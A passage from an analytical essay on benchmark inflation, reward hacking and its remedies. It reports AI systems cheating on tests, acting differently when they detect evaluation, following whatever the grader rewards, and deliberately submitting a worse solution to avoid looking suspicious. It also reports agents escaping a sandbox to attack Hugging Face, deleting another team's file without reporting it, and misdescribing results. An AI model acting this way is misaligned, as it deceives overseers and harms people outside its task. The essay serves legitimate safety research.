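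The Arena's operators said the ranking wasn't unfair just because one developer chose to run more tests than another, since they invited all developers to submit more models. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. However, Cohere's researchers learned about the practice only after asking the organisers why their model appeared so rarely, so not all developers seem to have known about the option.

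Private testing also gives a developer more data. Each variant receives prompts from Arena users. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company can use those prompts to prepare its next model.

### How much does picking the winner add?

Giving everyone the same number of private tests would make the ranking fairer, but the published scores would still be too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models will differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

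Suppose a developer tests n equally good variants and publishes the highest score. If the errors are normally distributed with standard error s, the published score is too high on average by s times the average maximum of n standard normal values. That average is 0.56 for two variants and 2.00 for 27.

Variants usually differ in quality as well. If their true scores have a standard deviation of t, the apparent gain is √(s² + t²) times the same maximum, and a fraction t²/(s² + t²) of it is real, in the sense that new voters would confirm it. With s = 11, the average gains in points are:

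| Variants tested | Identical variants: apparent gain | Real gain | Variants that differ (t = 20): apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 | 0 | 27 | 20 |
| 10 | 17 | 0 | 35 | 27 |
| 27 | 22 | 0 | 46 | 35 |

Testing 27 identical variants would add little, because a 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against the other model. In a crowded ranking, that lead could still move a model up several places. The inflation also shrinks as new votes come in. If a developer picks the winning variant after 3,000 votes and users then cast 9,000 more, the average over all 12,000 retains only a quarter of the inflation.

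When the variants differ, most of the gain is real. Cohere entered two versions of a larger model that had both looked strong in its internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in simulations, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of results and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

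A real gain in votes may come from better answers or just from a style that voters like. Collecting more votes will remove the statistical inflation, but a developer still can't tell from the votes which of these produced the gain.

### A new test for ImageNet

Image recognition provides the best evidence that a benchmark can remain useful after years of optimisation. ImageNet's main test requires a model to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. After a neural network won the 2012 competition by a wide margin, researchers spent years choosing new designs partly by their scores on the same test images. They might have been picking designs that happened to suit those photographs.

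In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing models on new photographs, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models stayed in much the same order, and a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If later models had improved mainly by adapting to the old photographs, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

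ImageNet's test has 50,000 images, which helps explain why so much selection did so little damage. With that many images, the score of a model that is right 76% of the time has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Picking the best of 10,000 equally good models would inflate the score by less than one point on average. The old scores did overstate how well the models would do on new photographs, but a higher score still predicted a better model, so this doesn't meet even El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition of weak Goodhart.

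Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. The ImageNet result suggests one reason. Researchers can use a benchmark to pick the better of two designs even if both scores are too high.

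### Do rankings of language models hold up as well?

Developers competing on ImageNet mostly trained their models on the same images, but developers of language models choose their own data, so one company may prepare for a benchmark much more than another. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue that this difference alone could explain why one family of models appears better than another. To make preparation more equal, they fine-tune every model on the same relevant data before testing it. Outsiders can rarely do this with models whose weights are private.

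Many tests of language models are also small. If a model has an even chance of solving each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, its score on a single run has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and the best score from ten runs will be, on average, 14 points above its true level. Developers can reduce this error by averaging over many runs, but averaging won't help if the 30 problems happen to suit the model.

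Some recent results resemble the drop in accuracy on ImageNet. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model's score on a hacking benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have memorized the old vulnerabilities from its training data, or the new version may be harder. Scores for many models on both versions would help distinguish between these explanations, as they did for ImageNet.

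Models with high scores can also do disappointing work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its overall index of capabilities. This is evidence that a high score doesn't mean a model is ready for a job, but it doesn't show that the index ranks models in the wrong order.

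Cheating is a bigger threat to rankings, because some models do it more than others. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of security exercises. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

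Inflated scores can rank models in the wrong order unless every score is inflated by the same factor. Suppose one model passes 50% of the tasks but solves only 10% legitimately, while another passes 40% and solves 35% legitimately. The benchmark will rank the weaker model first. This could not happen on ImageNet, where the models only classified images and had no way to look up the labels.

### Tests of cheating as targets

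Researchers now publish benchmarks that measure cheating. Cheating on a test can do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested had cheated on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

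In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. To measure reward hacking, Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

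In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This would have counted as a success if the score measured only free space.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that the company pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

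A public ranking has the benefit of giving companies a reason to reduce cheating, but they could improve their rank by reducing it only in this kind of test. Keeping the test items private prevents developers from training on the exact scenarios, but they can still build similar ones. Training on similar data can raise scores, as Arena data did for Cohere's models on ArenaHard.

#### When a model knows it is being measured

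A model that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests. A November blog post, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, provides some early evidence of this. The researcher gave Anthropic's Claude models a honeypot, a task containing a tempting and fairly obvious way to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

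| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line made little difference to the older model but a large difference to the newer one. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days, and later withdrew a title that had called the model "paranoid". The work also tested only one change of wording, in one environment where the model was known to cheat.

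A more innocent explanation is also possible. Fable 5.2 might just be better than Fable 5.1 at inferring, from a line about measuring behaviour, that shortcuts are unwelcome. Telling models not to cheat often works to some extent. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

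But other results from the same work are harder to explain that way. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet peralice read the transcripts and found that Fable 5.2 had sometimes described its solutions inaccurately, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark. It seemed about as prone as Opus 5.5 to lie, exaggerate and take advantage of weak graders. The biggest improvement was on the obvious traps, where cheating is easiest to test for.

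#### Learning what the grader wants

Training could produce this pattern if it teaches a model to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning. Rogero cites their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI.

It is hard to distinguish a model that values honesty from one that wants a high grade by ordinary testing, because both will be honest if the grader rewards honesty. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit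 promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. In coding tasks, the researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model on average increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents instead gave users and developers conflicting preferences, which makes it less likely that training had only made the model more responsive to the documents in general.

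These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. The increase also varied between tasks. But Højmark and colleagues point out that safety training may not fix the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims, which leaves training nothing to correct.

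The same ability can make the tests unreliable. The researchers put the grader's preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test. When they stated such preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would want. They also cite a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

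### What would a falling rate mean?

Cheating rates seem to be falling, at least among some companies' newest models. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated 14.1% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Developers may have made their models more trustworthy, but it's also possible that models have become better at recognising tests, or that developers have trained away only the kinds of cheating that tests cover.

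Both can be true at once. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests, cheats at a rate c in those, and cheats at a rate u when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. The measured rate is then

a × c + (1 − a) × u

The rates for Fable 5.2 with and without the extra line give c = 7% and u = 34%. If the model recognised none of its tests, the measured rate would be 34%. If it recognised 90% of them, the measured rate would be 9.7%, although its behaviour in ordinary use would be the same. A developer who saw only the measured rate would think cheating had fallen by more than two thirds.

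However, the honeypot results also support the view that the improvement is real. Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than Fable 5.1 (34% compared with 57%). The newer model could have suspected a test without being told, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Gray Swan's private items are further evidence of real improvement, because a model can't have memorised them and can't achieve a low rate across 25 scenarios just by avoiding one familiar trap.

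Better detection of cheating would make the measured rates more accurate, but would not show which interpretation is right. Human reviewers and AI judges both miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore describes a benchmark with planted exploits, where a program can detect whenever a model uses one. This should give reliable counts of those exploits. But if models learn to recognise planted exploits, the counts could fall while other cheating continues.

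OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and wrote that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. A test built after training is better evidence because training can't have targeted it directly, though a model may still recognise it as a test.

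To choose between the readings, researchers need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits, and in 43% of transcripts they linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has published something close to a, but not the difference between c and u.

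## What limits the damage, and what does it cost?

With better tests, developers would know how often their models cheat, but they also need ways to prevent cheating and the other losses that can accompany a rising score. They can optimise less, improve the proxy, score more qualities, close off exploits, or change what a model learns from a successful exploit.

### Optimising less

The usual way to limit optimisation is the KL penalty, which greatly improved the results in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings. But it penalises good changes to the policy as much as bad ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to change when they are confident the change will help. Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as inadequate by itself. It can fail when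 the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, and how far the policy should be allowed to diverge depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a newer variant that applies the KL penalty only to the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the prompt, not to those of its answer. The idea is that a model that learns to hack also comes to represent the task differently. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. Three tasks are not many, and some exploits may not require a change in how the model represents the task.

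Early stopping requires developers to know when to stop, and they may not be able to tell from the training reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, to mark each answer against a list of criteria. On a separate medical benchmark, the model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training reward kept rising almost to the end of training.

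Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a better judge. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the criteria. The gap narrows as the policy learns to do unprompted what the criteria ask for. In all four of their main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave the highest scores. Stopping there keeps the best result of the run but can't improve on it. (Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule and the chi-squared bound offer guarantees, but they need information about the goal that developers often lack.)

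A quantiliser chooses at random among the top fraction of options instead of taking the best. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the proxy mistakenly scores that answer above all others. The remaining scores are normally distributed. If a developer draws 1,000 answers, the choice of rule has these approximate effects:

| Rule | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of the harmful answer |
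|---|---|---|
| Pick any answer | 0 | 0.1% |
| Pick at random from the top 100 | 1.75 | 1% |
| Pick at random from the top 10 | 2.67 | 10% |
| Pick the best | 3.24 | 63% |

Choosing at random from the top tenth of answers by proxy score makes any answer at most ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This multiplies the average harm by at most ten, however bad the proxy's errors are. But it gives up nearly half of the possible gain in score, which is a real loss if the proxy is sound. The limit on harm is also useful only if the reference policy is fairly safe, and it weakens over a series of choices. An agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of harm, has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once.

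### Improving the proxy

As the policy changes, developers can retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of its answers. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that this would help, but they did not test it. Each round needs more human judgments, and raters who mistake confidence for accuracy will do so again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may come to share blind spots.

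In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model on how the company's senior engineers reacted to a coding assistant they used at work. An AI judge labelled the engineers' replies in about 536,000 rounds of conversation as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding opening requests, only 3.5% were positive and 20% were negative, since satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next task. The team trained directly on these labels because it expected a stronger policy to exploit any fixed reward model. The new model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is evidence for using people's reactions, but not specifically for keeping them up to date. Engineers can also notice a failure more easily than users who can't see that a booking didn't go through.

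#### Groups of reward models

Developers can combine several reward models into an ensemble, hoping that their mistakes will differ. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a small language model from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times to make 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers from a set of 16 more than half the time.

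The researchers then used best-of-n to select summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the separately pretrained ensembles also showed the fewest declines in quality. But pretraining five models is expensive. The judge was also trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, and the researchers measured more over-optimisation when they used a judge that wasn't.

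Ensembles did not help when all the reward models made the same mistake. In one experiment, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the average reward model, which keeps any bias the reward models share. Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared with the others. Averaging five reward models reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, but adding more can't bring it below 0.5.

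### Scoring more qualities

If a quality gets worse because nobody scored it, developers can add it to the reward, but then they can over-optimise that component too. Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each component of the reward a target near the point where raising it further stops helping.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. To find the target reward, the researchers trained policies without a KL penalty and compared their rewards with a gold model's scores. They then trained a policy to reach that target while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. A multiplier sets how strongly training pushes towards the target, so there is no incentive to go far beyond it. Finding the target takes extra training runs and a trusted measure of the goal.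 With several reward components, one target may also depend on another. For example, the best length for an answer depends on how much useful information it contains.

#### Are rubrics gamed too?

A rubric divides quality into many written criteria. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but models have learned to exploit it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

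Some of the damage comes from the judge's errors. In the medical run judged by GPT-4o-mini, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% later. Often the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. With a better but more expensive judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge and reproduced this kind of exploitation under controlled conditions.

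A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The three strong models compared answers from before and after training with the better judge. With the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it, they chose the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for concision, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

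The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or required the answer to leave something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead. The researchers measured unscored and barely scored qualities before and after training, so there is good evidence that these got worse. But all the judges were AI models, and each set-up had only one training run. Adding more criteria against errors and padding, then training again, would test the explanation.

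*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can then no longer rely on credit for being well organised. If three criteria are nearly the same, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together.

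Dropout requires no extra calls to the judge. On science questions, it raised the average score that a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak was 69.8% with dropout and 67.5% without it, so a developer who could stop at the right moment would gain only 2.3 points from dropout. Finding that moment took regular checks by the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

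Developers can also look for defects in a rubric before training begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes.

### Hardening the checks

When a program checks a model's work, developers can remove opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up code. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution would have taken about eight. When o3 could not access that file, it solved the task honestly.

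Hardening the environment meant restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code, randomising intermediate results and verifying each step. Together these measures cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models' success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The two most effective measures reduced exploits by 41.5% and 36.9% when used alone, much less than the combination did.

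On harder versions of the tasks, which offered no new ways to cheat, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from zero to 1.2%. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless developers keep improving the checks as models improve. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained partly to repair software, describes a leak that is easy to overlook: building a project with the correct fix in place can leave behind files that reveal the fix. The model's developers therefore screen its environments before training and audit its behaviour throughout.

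#### Monitoring during training

Thaman tested finished models, while the Qwen team studied training. The team had already removed later versions of the code and cut off the internet where a task didn't need it. After that, attempts that tampered with the test system passed 41.5% of the time, compared with an average of 60.0%. But attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72.3% of the time, so training would still have rewarded them.

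The team therefore added a monitor that examined everything the agent did and penalised suspicious behaviour, such as opening the original fix. An AI reviewer regularly read new transcripts and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. These are averages over three benchmarks:

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged exploit | 40.2% | 60.5% |
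| Passed with a flagged exploit | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the worse model. However, the monitor that penalised exploits during training also counted them afterwards, so any kind of exploit missing from its list would appear as an honest pass. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* acknowledges that training against a monitor can also hide a behaviour instead of removing it.

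*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. The monitor experiment is consistent with this, but it compared training with and without a monitor, so it doesn't show how much updating the monitor helps. More elaborate checks aren't always better. For larger programs, the team used an AI evaluator and repeatedly revised its instructions. The revisions raised its accuracy at picking the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a final one that added long lists of prohibitions lowered it to 59.6%.

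### Changing what the model learns from an exploit

Even good checks will miss some exploits. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model with an instruction that permits or requests the exploit, then remove the instruction before release. The model can learn from this training to exploit only when told to.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. Models trained with the instruction later hacked less and solved more problems correctly. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well, so the content matters. The hint in *Countdown-Code* was also an inoculation prompt, and removing it almost ended the hacking.

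The largest reported benefit of inoculation is less misbehaviour outside the original task. In Anthropic's experiments, it reduced the broader misbehaviour that followed from learning to hack by 75–90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026). *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar benefit with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In tests that included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague, inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Another replication cited in that paper found no measurable benefit.

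The inoculated Llama models still learned to hack during training, so the method did not protect the original task. Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the same message earlier by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when asked, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents.

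Users can also sometimes trigger the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three models on reckless advice, with an English instruction that asked for it. When a user later typed that instruction, up to 32% of the models' answers to unrelated questions showed broader misbehaviour. The researchers then replaced the instruction with an invented token and removed that token from the finished model so that no user could enter it. This reduced the figure to at most 8%. The new method also worked against reward hacking but failed against sycophancy and harassment.

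*Conditional misalignment* reports that other prompts can bring the behaviour back by accident, including some that mean the opposite of the original instruction. The risk varies between models and datasets. In a replication with one Qwen model, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that harmless cues led to misbehaviour in only 3 of 721 answers. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

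### Letting people overrule the numbers

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, and had not blocked launches directly because of them. It also planned an early trial for some releases, in which volunteers could give feedback.

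Using people's judgment this way has the advantage of applying little optimisation. If testers choose the best of three finished models, the KL divergence of that selection is only about 0.43. But if a company keeps adjusting a model until the testers stop objecting, their approval becomes another proxy. False alarms could also delay good models, and testers can miss problems. Some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about the GPT-4o update's tone and style than about sycophancy. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the commitment works, since companies rarely announce the models they decide not to release.

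### Narrower models and simpler metrics

The remedies so far mostly add safeguards to general-purpose models. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the way companies build these models is part of the problem. Companies train the same network for coding, legal work, mathematics and other tasks, each with its own score. He argues that every round of training may improve one skill but distort the model's behaviour elsewhere, producing what he calls "distorted intelligence", though he accepts that models are too opaque for anyone to be sure of this. He proposes confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and using simpler metrics that are harder to game.

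There is good evidence that training for one purpose can change behaviour elsewhere, as with OpenAI's goblins and the Anthropic models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. If a company used separate models for separate jobs, a bad habit learned in one job would be less likely to affect the others. Developers might also find it easier to anticipate how a model could fail if it worked in only one domain.

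But a simple metric can still be easy to game, because simplifying a metric usually means leaving more out of it. In one experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model on the narrow task of summarising news articles and scored only whether each summary was consistent with its article. The model learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it less to get wrong, and using an ensemble of reward models did not prevent this. Unit tests are simple too, and *The Verification Horizon* describes them as covering only "a thin layer of intent".

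Acemoglu's main example also counts partly against the proposal. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a security benchmark, already a clearly defined domain with a definite measure of success. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Better access controls would have addressed that failure more directly than a narrower model.

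Narrow training can also have broad effects. Africa and Holmes note that fine-tuning a general model on reckless sports advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Acemoglu thinks applications that use only some of a general model's abilities are more realistic than models built from scratch for one domain, but such applications could inherit the general model's problems. Narrower models would also be less useful for work that spans several domains. A lawyer working on a medical negligence case, for example, needs to know some medicine as well as law.

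Researchers could test whether specialising a model limits the damage by training a legal model and a general one on the same legal metric, then comparing qualities that the metric omits, such as candour about weak arguments. If both models lost candour equally, specialising would not have helped, and the metric would need fixing.
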